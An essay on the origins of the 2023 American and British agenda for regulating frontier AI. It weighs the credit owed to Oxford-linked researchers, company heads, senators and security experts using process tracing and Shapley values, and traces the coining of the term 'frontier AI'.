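# Who shaped the 2023 agenda for regulating frontier AI: the evidence on causal credit

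## The 2023 agenda and its four proposed sources

In 2023 the American and British governments took up a set of proposals for regulating "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. A growing number of researchers and officials thought these models might pose severe risks to public safety. Supporters of the proposals wanted the state to license the companies that build such models, to be told about the largest training runs (the long computations that produce a model), and to test the models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. People disagree about where the proposals came from. Some trace them to a fairly small group of researchers with ties to the University of Oxford. Others credit, or blame, the heads of AI companies, members of Congress or national-security experts.

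The proposals were a departure, at least in Britain, where ministers had preferred to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that preference from a 2018 House of Lords report, which described the real risks of AI as "far more mundane" than superintelligence, to a government policy paper of July 2022. As late as March 2023, ministers wrote that it would be premature to take specific action on foundation models, the large models that can serve many purposes.

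The argument for stepping in earlier is roughly that rules about use come too late, because some dangerous abilities appear without warning, companies cannot reliably stop people from misusing a released model, and other developers soon match it. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, compare the remedy to aviation, where a federal agency approves a new aeroplane before it flies and other rules deal with pilots and passengers. They suggest that companies should have to convince a regulator that the risks of the riskiest models are acceptable, since a company knows far more about its model than the regulator does. They expect such rules to affect only the few firms that can afford the computing power, but concede that the burden could concentrate the market further. Ritchie and colleagues report a similar objection from critics, that the approach would centralise power,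 and another that it would draw attention to speculative dangers.

### The five parts of the agenda

It helps to take the agenda apart, because its parts had different histories and ended the year with very different legal force.

1. A name for the class of models. Any rule has to pick out the models it covers, and "frontier AI" became the usual label, notably through a July 2023 paper on how to regulate them. Its authors built danger into the definition: a frontier model could have abilities that severely threaten public safety. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, adopt a later official definition, under which a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing systems. A harmless model can qualify under the later definition but not under the earlier one.
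2. Licensing, a rule that a developer needs government permission before training or releasing certain models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed to restrict work on models like OpenAI's GPT-4 to licence holders. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), applicants would have had to test their models for potential harm before deployment and disclose later failures.
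3. Company commitments, which are voluntary promises about safety. Seven companies made a set of them to the White House in July 2023.
4. Reporting of training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 obliged developers to tell the federal government about any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a compute threshold above anything that companies had reached by then.
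5. State testing bodies. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the United States announced its own at about the same time. The British AI Safety Institute reported within months that it had begun to test advanced models before their release.

Licensing was the most demanding of the five and made the least progress. At the end of 2023 the label was in wide use, the promises were in place, the reporting rule existed and two governments had testing bodies, but no American or British developer needed a licence. Even the reporting rule was weak. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out that it was unclear what, if anything, the government could do if the Commerce Department learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale. An account of influence will therefore mislead if it treats putting licensing on the agenda, which shaped only a debate, as equivalent to putting reporting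 there, which shaped a legal duty.

### Timeline, November 2022 to November 2023

Most of the timeline below comes from Ritchie and colleagues. The exact dates of several events come from the Institute for Government (2023), the White House (2023), the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), and Schuett and colleagues.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training runs larger than GPT-4.
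- 29 March 2023: The British government publishes its "pro-innovation" white paper on AI regulation.
- Spring 2023: The British government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce.
- 4 May 2023: Vice President Harris and senior officials meet the heads of four American AI companies.
- 16 May 2023: A Senate Judiciary subcommittee holds a hearing on rules for AI.
- May 2023: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.
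- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, releases a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
- 7 June 2023: Sunak announces an international summit on AI safety.
- July 2023: Twenty-four authors publish the paper on frontier AI regulation.
- 21 July 2023: The White House announces the commitments of seven companies.
- 8 September 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley publish their licensing framework.
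- 13 September 2023: Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer holds his first AI Insight Forum.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs the executive order.
- 1–2 November 2023: Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but Hawley and Blumenthal returned that September with a bill that would require developers to put advanced models through a federal evaluation programme before selling them across state lines (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*). British ministers have promised a law on frontier developers but have not passed one.

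### Company leaders, Congress and security experts

Some concrete evidence supports each of the rival candidates. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate subcommittee on 16 May that he would create a new agency to license the most capable AI, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). That month, three company heads met Sunak in Downing Street. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) confirms the meeting, but the claim that the three argued for a British-led summit rests on Ritchie and colleagues, who cite later press reports.

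Senators had views of their own. At the same May hearing, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham (a Republican), Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Hawley was circulating five principles for AI legislation by 7 June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2023), three months before he and Blumenthal published their joint framework. Schumer ran a separate process, which opened with a closed-door meeting with business leaders, according to Kramer Levin's *US Senate Holds Hearing on Bipartisan AI Framework*.

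The national-security experts are a looser group of people in Washington think tanks, commissions and agencies who study weapons, intelligence and rivalry with China. In June 2023 the executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software. But in its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt helped to lead, advised caution about regulation and gave more attention to winning the AI race and to export controls. Part of this community moved towards licensing between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT is the obvious possible cause, though not the only one.

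### FHI, GovAI and the meaning of "from Oxford"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the future of civilisation. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by a former member, who warns that it is not unbiased. For the first few years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and much of their work concerned the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main topic from about 2011. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines that outthink people, in 2014. In 2017 FHI started a programme on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should handle the technology. Staff numbers peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic. The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced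 in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. FHI was therefore already in decline in 2023, when it supposedly set the agenda of two governments.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was the more active body by that time. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, founded it within FHI in 2018. GovAI names two predecessors, the Oxford programme of 2017 and a research group at Yale from 2016, so even its origins lie partly outside Oxford.

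GovAI left the university in 2021. Sandberg writes that it left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* gives a different reason: DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, had offered Dafoe a senior post, the university would not let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. The two accounts are compatible, since the announcement also mentions lower administrative overhead as an attraction of independence. But the second matters more for questions of credit, because it puts GovAI's founder on the staff of a leading AI company two years before that company's chief executive met Sunak.

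The separation was also incomplete. GovAI dates the new nonprofit to 29 October 2021. It stayed in the same Oxford building as FHI, with FHI research fellow Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president. Yet most of its members already worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. By May 2024 it had 25 people. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* puts its spending for that year at $3.9 million and records memos for British policymakers and staff on loan to the British technology department.

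Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though the hiring freeze left much of the second grant unspent. By 2023 it had given GovAI more than any other funder had. It also funded much AI policy work elsewhere, so a grant from Open Philanthropy does not by itself show a tie to Oxford.

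"From Oxford" can therefore mean at least three things. If it refers to the university, the claim is weak, because GovAI had been independent for more than a year when ChatGPT appeared. If it refers to people, it covers far more, since former staff and fellows of the two centres had moved into AI companies, government and think tanks such as CSET. If it refers to ideas, it may cover too much. It would include anyone who worried about advanced AI after reading *Superintelligence*, even people who never met an Oxford researcher and might have reached the same worry through another book.

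Even a single paper can be hard to label as Oxford work or national-security work. Schuett and colleagues give GovAI's address as Oxford. One of the five authors also lists the University of Oxford, another lists a security think tank in Washington, and a third lists only RAND, the American policy research organisation.

The most usable sense of "Oxford-linked" is the one about people, which covers anyone who had worked or trained at FHI or GovAI before the event in question. This test is still blunt, because GovAI's seasonal fellowships last three months and took in 24 people in 2023 alone, and a summer in Oxford is weak evidence that someone's later views came from there. But it rests on facts that outsiders can check, unlike a test of intellectual descent.

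### The question

There are three possible answers. One source may have supplied most of the agenda's five parts, while the others adopted what it had prepared. Several sources may have reached similar proposals separately, each reacting to ChatGPT and borrowing from familiar models such as drug approval or nuclear safety. Or the sources may have needed one another to produce the agenda, with researchers drafting proposals, companies consenting to them and politicians choosing among them.

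The answer may differ for licensing, the reporting rule and the British institute. Having different employers also does not make people independent sources. If a senator had taken the idea of a licence from a company head, who had taken it from a policy adviser trained at GovAI, three people at three institutions would have voiced it, but the idea would have had one origin.

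## How credit for a policy can be judged

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon, is the best-known account of how governments take up proposals. Kingdon separates three "streams". In the problem stream, issues gain or lose officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often with no particular problem in mind. The politics stream changes with elections, changes of government and public opinion. A major change becomes possible when the three come together in a "policy window". DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note that these windows are often brief. The release of ChatGPT may well have opened one in 2023, but it did not determine which proposals governments would adopt.

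Those proposals usually take years to form. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces passages from Kingdon's book in which researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. Kingdon compares this to the primeval soup of early biology, in which molecules collided and combined. New ideas do appear, but more of the change comes from recombining old ones. A licence for AI models fits this description fairly well, since it combines an old device, the approval an aircraft maker needs, with a newer worry about what large models can do.

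Kingdon thought it futile to look for the first source of a policy. According to SuperSummary's study guide to his book, this is because ideas come from many places and tracing them backwards leads to an infinite regress. For example, a senator may have taken a licensing proposal from a witness at a hearing, who took it from a research paper that based it on aviation law, which grew out of some earlier permit. It is not obvious where to stop tracing the proposal back.

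Despite this warning, one can still ask the narrower question of whether a senator and a company head are separate sources. Answering it requires tracing the idea back only far enough to see whether they got it from the same people. If both simply had aviation law in mind, they borrowed independently from a well-known model.

According to the study guide, Kingdon also distinguished between visible participants, such as presidents, prominent members of Congress and the media, who affect which subjects get attention, and hidden specialists, who affect which options are considered. So a senator and a researcher can both have shaped a bill without competing for the same credit. This distinction may apply less well in Britain. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that Kingdon was describing the American federal government, and that the separate streams partly reflect its separation of responsibilities.

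### Invention, readiness and adoption

Inventing an idea, keeping it ready for use and getting it adopted are separate achievements, and different people may deserve the credit for each. Readiness is the easiest to overlook. Most policy windows close before anyone can exploit them, according to Cairney and Zahariadis, so a proposal that specialists begin to draft when the window opens will often come too late. Being ready means having a usable text, answers to the obvious objections and some officials who know whom to call.

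In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt compared two well-prepared American campaigns. Before the health care law of 2010, advocacy groups and think tanks had outlined a workable reform plan and given it to presidential candidates, and foundations had spent years bringing possible opponents, such as small businesses, into talks. Supporters of a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions had also prepared for more than a decade, with large businesses and a former vice president's Oscar-winning film on their side, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Preparation evidently does not guarantee adoption. It is harder to tell from two cases how much preparation helps, and Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference between them may have been mainly luck.

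Adoption has a stricter meaning. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines it as the selection of one idea among competitors and its formal adoption as public policy. By that standard, someone can claim credit for the adoption of the reporting rule, but nobody can claim it for licensing, because licensing was not adopted.

Different kinds of credit require different evidence. A dated text can show that someone had an idea early, and a draft in an official's hands can show that the idea was ready. Showing who got it adopted requires knowing why officials chose it, and they rarely publish their reasons in detail.

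### Process tracing

Process tracing is the usual method for such questions. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. The researcher works out what traces each rival explanation should have left, then looks for them. Collier sets out four tests, which differ in whether a hypothesis must pass them to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

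Suppose that a research institute claims to be the source of a reporting clause in an executive order, on the ground that the clause came from one of its memos. The tests might then look like this:

| Test | Example of a clue | If researchers find the clue | If the clue is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | An official who worked on the order had attended the institute's seminars | The claim is slightly more plausible | The claim is slightly less plausible |
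| Hoop | The drafters knew the memo's contents before they settled the clause | The claim survives | The claim fails |
| Smoking gun | An early draft repeats an arithmetical slip that appears in the memo | The claim has strong support | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | The complete drafting file shows that the clause came in with the memo and that nobody else had proposed one | The claim stands and its rivals fail | The claim fails |

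The same clue can be a strong or a weak test, depending on what the researcher already knows. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead racehorse trainer has a surgical knife on him. If carrying such a knife is extraordinary, it proves that he meant to injure the horse, but if it is only somewhat unusual, it may be a coincidence. The same applies to numbers in policy texts. Two documents may both set a threshold at 10^26 operations by coincidence, because it is a round number, but a shared threshold of 3.7 × 10^25 would almost certainly not be a coincidence.

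Mahoney, another writer on the method, notes that, in general, hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is considerable doubt about them. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, and BetterEvaluation, a resource for people who assess programmes, says this is true in its own field. Collier deals with the shortage by combining tests. In his example, Sherlock Holmes rules out two human suspects and concludes, largely from weak clues, that the horse was responsible because no other suspect is left.

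That kind of elimination works badly for the 2023 agenda because it requires a complete list of candidates, only one of whom can be responsible. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepts Sherry Zaks's argument that rival explanations need not exclude each other. A company head may have persuaded a senator that some kind of licence was necessary, while a researcher supplied its terms. Evidence against the company head's influence would then not strengthen the case for the researcher's.

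The addendum also recommends using Bayesian methods to treat the strength of a clue as a matter of degree. The strength depends on how much more likely the clue would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A clue that is twice as likely if the claim is true doubles the odds of the claim, and three such clues multiply the odds by eight if they are independent. But if a seminar, a citation and a job offer all result from one friendship between a researcher and an official, together they little more than double the odds. A long list of links between two groups can therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

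### What citations, wording, staffing and timing can prove

A citation in a policy document is good evidence that its writers knew of the cited work by the time they published, but poor evidence that the work changed their minds, because people often look for references after they have decided what to recommend. Citations also favour researchers, who cite each other, over people such as chief executives, whose conversations with ministers go uncited. Bills and executive orders seldom have footnotes at all. Anyone who counted citations would therefore probably conclude that academics had set the agenda, even if they had not.

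Shared wording can come closer to proof. If an unusual phrase appears in a memo and later in an official text, it probably came from the memo, unless both documents copied a third. A common phrase is weaker evidence. By the autumn of 2023 almost everyone in the field was saying "frontier AI", so a writer could have picked it up anywhere. Even a copied sentence may not show that the memo influenced the decision, since an official can decide for one reason and then borrow a convenient sentence to describe the decision. Government lawyers also rewrite what they receive, so a proposal can become law without any of its original wording.

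Staffing can show that someone had an opportunity to influence a policy. If a former GovAI fellow worked in the team that wrote it, the fellow could have carried ideas into it, but this doesn't show that the fellow argued for them or that anyone listened. Selection is also a serious difficulty, because an official who already worries about dangerous models will tend to hire people who share the worry. Staffing evidence still has some value. Teles and Schmitt describe organisations that deliberately train young advocates, regularly lose them to more prominent employers, and count this turnover as a success. Where an organisation sets out to place people, a placement is at least a sign that its plan was working.

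Timing is most useful for ruling out influence. The paper on frontier AI regulation came out in July 2023, so its publication cannot have prompted Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency on 16 May. Its ideas could still have reached him earlier, because researchers circulate drafts and talk to people for months before they publish. The date that matters is when the idea reached the person who used it, and outsiders can seldom establish that. Coming first is also weak evidence of influence when a shock such as ChatGPT has led many people to work on the same problem at once. Their proposals will appear within weeks of each other, in an order that may depend on how quickly each was edited.

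Even perfect evidence that a clause came from one institute's memo would not show that the clause depended on the memo, because someone else might have supplied much the same clause a week later.

### Counterfactual credit and Shapley values

Counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given participant. It works for an outcome with a single cause, but when there are several causes, the credits can add up to less or more than the whole. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so neither gets any credit. But if two donors each give half the money that a project needs, each gets credit for the whole project.

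A simple model of a policy shows why this matters. Suppose that the policy needs a shock, S, and at least one of two advocates, A and B, who has a proposal ready. All three are present and the government adopts the policy. Take away A, and B supplies the proposal. Take away B, and A does. Each advocate's counterfactual credit is therefore zero, and the shock's is the whole policy. (The zeros assume that each advocate was certain to succeed alone. If each had a separate 70% chance, the presence of both would raise the overall chance from 70% to 91%, so either one would be worth 21 points.)

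The Shapley value, which takes its name from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is a way to divide the credit so that it adds up. One imagines the participants arriving one at a time, notes what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. For a participant *i* among *n*, the formula is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

Here T is any group of the other participants, |T| is its size, and v is what a group achieves by itself. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before *i*. Sempere explains that only this formula meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the value of two steps together is the sum of their separate values.

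With three participants there are six orders. In each of them one arrival completes the policy and gets the credit for that order:

| Order of arrival | Who completes the policy if A and B are independent | Who completes it if B exists only because of A |
|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | A | A |
| S, B, A | B | A |
| A, S, B | S | S |
| B, S, A | S | A |
| A, B, S | S | S |
| B, A, S | S | S |
| **Shares** | **S 2/3, A 1/6, B 1/6** | **S 1/2, A 1/2, B 0** |

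In the right-hand column, A trained B, who would otherwise never have taken up the subject. A world with S and B but not A therefore has no advocate, so B adds nothing in any order. A's share triples, from 1/6 to 1/2. A's counterfactual credit rises from zero to the whole policy, because removing A now removes B as well. The two columns differ only in B's past, since everyone did the same things in the year of the policy.

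Real cases will usually fall between the columns. Let *p* be the chance that B would have become an equally able advocate without A. The shares are then (3 + p)/6 for S, (3 − 2p)/6 for A and p/6 for B. If *p* is one half, A gets 1/3 and B gets 1/12. A dispute over whether Oxford researchers deserve most of the credit for some proposal may therefore be a dispute about *p*, the chance that the officials and company advisers who passed through Oxford would have become equally able advocates anyway.

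Credit also depends on whether A could have done B's job. The zero for B in the table holds only if A could. If A is a researcher whom no minister would have listened to, and B is the former student inside the ministry, then the policy needs S, A and B, and each gets 1/3 of the credit.

### Objections to using Shapley values

The calculation includes combinations that could never have occurred. In the right-hand column, B arrives before A in three of the six orders, though B became an advocate because of A's training. Computer scientists face a similar difficulty when they use Shapley values to explain a model's predictions. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) reports that most algorithms treat the inputs as independent of one another and so give weight to potentially impossible combinations. In the policy example, one could keep only the three orders in which A comes before B. S's share then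 becomes 2/3, A's falls by a third to 1/3, and B's stays at 0. The facts of the case do not determine which calculation is right.

The shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Two independent advocates get 1/3 between them, but 1/2 if one counts them as a single movement. Splitting the shock lowers the advocates' shares. If the policy needed both the release of ChatGPT and a government willing to act, each independent advocate's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Sempere found the same effect in an invented example about vaccination in India, where a charity's credit drops from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000 when one government is counted as ten necessary agencies. This is a problem for the 2023 agenda because there is no agreed way to decide whether "Congress" is one participant or several.

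Another difficulty is that the calculation needs a value for every possible group of participants, which means eight values for three participants and 1,024 for ten. Only the value for the full group is known from history. The rest are guesses, and stating the result as a fraction such as 1/6 can make them look like measurements.

Finally, a Shapley value is a poor guide to some decisions. B gets 1/6 in the left-hand column even though A alone would have been enough. This may be fair to B, as it would be to Leibniz. But a foundation deciding whether to pay for B when A is certain to succeed should use the counterfactual answer, that the money would not change the outcome.

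So the exact fractions are of little use for the history of a policy. The comparison between the columns is more useful, because credit moves from B to A when B depended on A, whichever way the orders are handled.

### Why the influence of advocacy is hard to evaluate

People who fund advocacy have faced these problems for a long time. Teles and Schmitt argue that the methods foundations use to evaluate a food bank or a job-training class are almost useless for political work. A food bank feeds people every day, but a political cause may show no progress for decades, in what the sociologist Verta Taylor called "abeyance", and then advance suddenly for reasons that have little to do with its advocates. Opponents also adapt, so a tactic that worked once may fail the next time. One group's work often benefits another, which makes it hard to say whose success it was.

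Teles and Schmitt also maintain that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, however many groups claim to have been decisive. If they are right, a claim that one institute or one company produced the whole 2023 agenda is doubtful from the start. But the principle is a generalisation from large campaigns such as health care reform, and it has less force against a claim about a single clause, which one person can write. They grant that results can sometimes reasonably be traced to the work behind them.

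They recommend that evaluators use trained judgement, as intelligence analysts do when they combine official reports with the word of insiders, some of them unreliable. They also recommend assessing organisations over long periods rather than judging single projects. This matters particularly for the reporting rule, because the order behind it lasted only about fifteen months. The advice is probably good for a funder choosing whom to support, but a historian has more reason to be uneasy with it, because outsiders cannot easily check a judgement that rests on private conversations.

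Teles and Schmitt warn that in these conversations advocates have strong incentives to overstate their own importance, and peers tend to be too harsh about competitors and too generous about friends. They still think that people inside a policy network generally know which colleagues officials take seriously. An insider's testimony is therefore useful, especially when it runs against the speaker's interest, as when an advocate credits a rival.

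## The term "frontier AI" and the July 2023 regulation paper

The term "frontier AI" is probably the easiest part of the agenda to trace, because people reuse it in dated documents. It also has some bearing on influence, since whoever defines it has a say in which models a rule about frontier AI will cover.

In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London and an advocate of "responsible AI", complained on social media that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda. He added that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, asked him for a source. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July 2023 paper on regulation, which had a few authors from OpenAI and many more from elsewhere, though he understood that people had used the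 term before then. Their exchange prompted Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, to look for the term's origin, a search she describes in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023).

### Uses of the phrase before 2023

The Oxford English Dictionary quotes a 1955 sentence about guided missiles that contains the phrase "frontier technology". Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for "frontier AI" and "frontier artificial intelligence", and skimmed the results from 2006 onwards. Most were irrelevant, because journalists often call AI the next or final frontier. The phrase itself turned up around 2018, in several cases in Chinese sources. In March 2018, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, had promised to train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". In April, CIO Magazine wrote that China was leading the way on "frontier AI research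 such as deep learning".

Her search of Scopus, a database of academic articles, returned nine results for "frontier AI" and three for the longer phrase. The earliest result for each was a 2019 article by Chinese researchers, one about medicine and the other about finance.

Nerlich describes the uses in Chinese news as quite neutral. In all of these examples, "frontier" means little more than "advanced" and describes research or technology in general, rather than a class of models singled out for special rules. The article on medicine comes closest, since its authors wanted guidelines for frontier AI in health care, but they were worried about medical ethics rather than public safety.

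So neither OpenAI nor GovAI coined the phrase, though Stilgoe could still be right about the sense in which the British government used it. Nerlich's account skips from 2019 to July 2023. Her two databases, which cover news and journals, mostly miss the blog posts, drafts and meetings where people in a small field tend to try out a new label. She reports no use by OpenAI or GovAI before July 2023 and records no example from Stilgoe.

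In the July paper, Anderljung, Korinek and their co-authors wrote of "what we term" frontier AI. Six months later Anderljung and Korinek, two of the lead authors, wrote that the paper had "introduced the term" for highly capable models that could be dangerous. The paper plausibly introduced this definition, but it did not introduce the phrase. It is also hard to say who "we" were, because some of the 24 authors contributed by attending a workshop on a draft. The phrase was probably in use at several companies and think tanks before anyone published it, and I doubt that even the people involved could now say who used it first.

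Later uses of "frontier" that look independent of the July paper may not be. On 20 July 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, advised the White House science office on policy for "frontier" systems (*Response to OSTP*, 2023). CNAS had published the July paper on its own website two weeks earlier, and Markus Anderljung and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the paper, listed CNAS among their affiliations.

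### What the July 2023 paper proposed

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* appeared on 6 July 2023, with Anderljung and Korinek as corresponding authors. They and their colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could" have dangerous capabilities. They chose "could" because many of the safeguards they wanted would have to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous.

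The models then in use did not yet seem to them to have such capabilities, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. The class may therefore have been empty when they named it. Their definition excluded narrow models, such as one that searches for toxic molecules, even if they were dangerous, because the authors thought more targeted rules would suit those models better. They conceded that the definition was too imprecise for regulation, and suggested looking first for candidates among models trained with a very large amount of computing power.

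The paper has three "building blocks" for regulation:

1. Standards. Governments, companies and outside experts would work out what developers of frontier models should have to do, and revise the requirements quickly as the technology changed.
2. Visibility. Developers would register and report their work, so that regulators knew what was coming. Protection for whistleblowers would help too.
3. Compliance. Voluntary certification is the mildest option. A supervisory authority could instead identify and penalise breaches, or the state could license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development.

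The paper also proposed a first set of safety standards. Developers would assess a model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, use the results to decide how to release it, and monitor it after release.

The paper overlaps heavily with the 2023 agenda, including the name, licensing, reporting and outside testing. Its authors also called self-regulation by companies an important first step. But this overlap is weak evidence that the paper was the source, because we would also expect it if the authors had gathered ideas already in circulation. One of them, the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin, more or less said they had. In *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, Avin (2023) wrote that the paper "joins many proposals" for regulating AI, at a time when everyone was talking about the subject. He was not a lead author, but he had no obvious reason to play the paper down.

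"Frontier AI Regulation" was more tentative about licensing than Sam Altman had been in his Senate testimony seven weeks earlier. In a summary for GovAI's blog, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager listed as an open question whether a licensing regime was warranted or feasible yet.

### An Oxford paper or a company paper

The 24 authors listed 22 affiliations, and the University of Oxford is not one of them. Four authors gave GovAI as an affiliation. Four gave OpenAI, and a fifth had worked on the paper as an OpenAI contractor. Two were at Google DeepMind and one was at Microsoft. Ó hÉigeartaigh was therefore right that most of the authors came from outside OpenAI.

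A headcount treats all 24 as equals, though, and the paper has notes on who did what. Six people led the work:

| Lead author | Affiliation in July 2023 | Main credited role |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI, CNAS | Writing and research |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Writing and research |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Writing and research |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | Editing and detailed input |
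| Anton Korinek | Brookings Institution, University of Virginia, GovAI | Editing and detailed input |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Editing and detailed input |

Two of the three leads credited with writing worked at OpenAI, which also posted the paper on its website the day it came out. Stilgoe's suspicion is therefore better founded than one would think from the headcount, though "coined by OpenAI" overstates the case. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raised the issue themselves, writing that the involvement of company employees naturally led to concern about bias and calling the suspicion "healthy".

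The same three writers also had ties to Oxford. Anderljung had been GovAI's deputy director, Leung had been on its senior staff, and O'Keefe had led a report that it published in 2020, when it was still part of FHI. Most of the writers therefore worked for OpenAI, but all of them had a background at GovAI. The paper seems best described as a joint one, with GovAI and OpenAI as the main partners. GovAI apparently saw it that way too, since its *How Should Frontier AI Models be Regulated?* (2023) names Anderljung and O'Keefe as the lead authors. How much of OpenAI's credit should go to Oxford depends on whether Leung and O'Keefe would have taken up the subject without GovAI, which is unclear from the paper.

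Treating the 24 authors as a coalition would also be a mistake. Under the authorship statement, people could contribute by giving detailed feedback or attending the workshop, and being listed did not imply that they agreed with every claim or that their employers endorsed the paper. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft is listed, for example, but that is not evidence that he or Microsoft wanted licences.

The people thanked for feedback on the paper include Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Jeremy Howard, whom Ritchie and colleagues cite for the objection that such regulation would centralise power. By the time the paper came out, its ideas had therefore reached at least one critic and all the leading American developers except Meta.

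### The renaming of the British taskforce

On 7 September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, announced that spring, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) attributes the change to "potentially significant frontier risks" but does not define "frontier AI". The government defined the term with the announcement, and both Nerlich and UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quote the definition. It is similar to the one in the July paper, and even closer to the one that Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had published on GovAI's blog on 10 July.

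| Part of the definition | July paper's introduction | GovAI's blog | British government, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" | "highly capable foundation models" |
| Possibility | "that could have" | "which could have" | "which could have" |
| Threshold | "dangerous capabilities sufficient to" | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to" | "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to" |
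| Severity | "pose severe risks to" | "severely threaten" | "severely threaten" |
| What is at risk | "public safety and global security" | "public safety and global security" | "public safety and global security" |

The paper and the blog post differ in three small places, and the government's definition matches the blog post in all three. Two people might both write "public safety and global security" by chance, but a match of twenty consecutive words is unlikely to be a coincidence. In process tracing, this is "smoking gun" evidence that whoever wrote the government's definition used the blog post or another text that repeated its sentence. It also shows that the wording came from the version by three GovAI researchers rather than the paper they had written with OpenAI. Ministers kept part of the phrase in their report to Parliament of 19 September, the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy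 Update* (2023), which described systems that could pose "significant risks to public safety and global security".

The match does not show that GovAI was the source of the policy. Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June. By 18 June, when the UK government published *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), ministers had also chosen a taskforce chairman who had publicly warned against a race to build ever more capable AI. Ritchie and colleagues treat that appointment as part of the taskforce's shift towards safety. The summit and the appointment were both decided before the paper and the blog post came out, so a sentence that an official copied in September cannot explain either decision.

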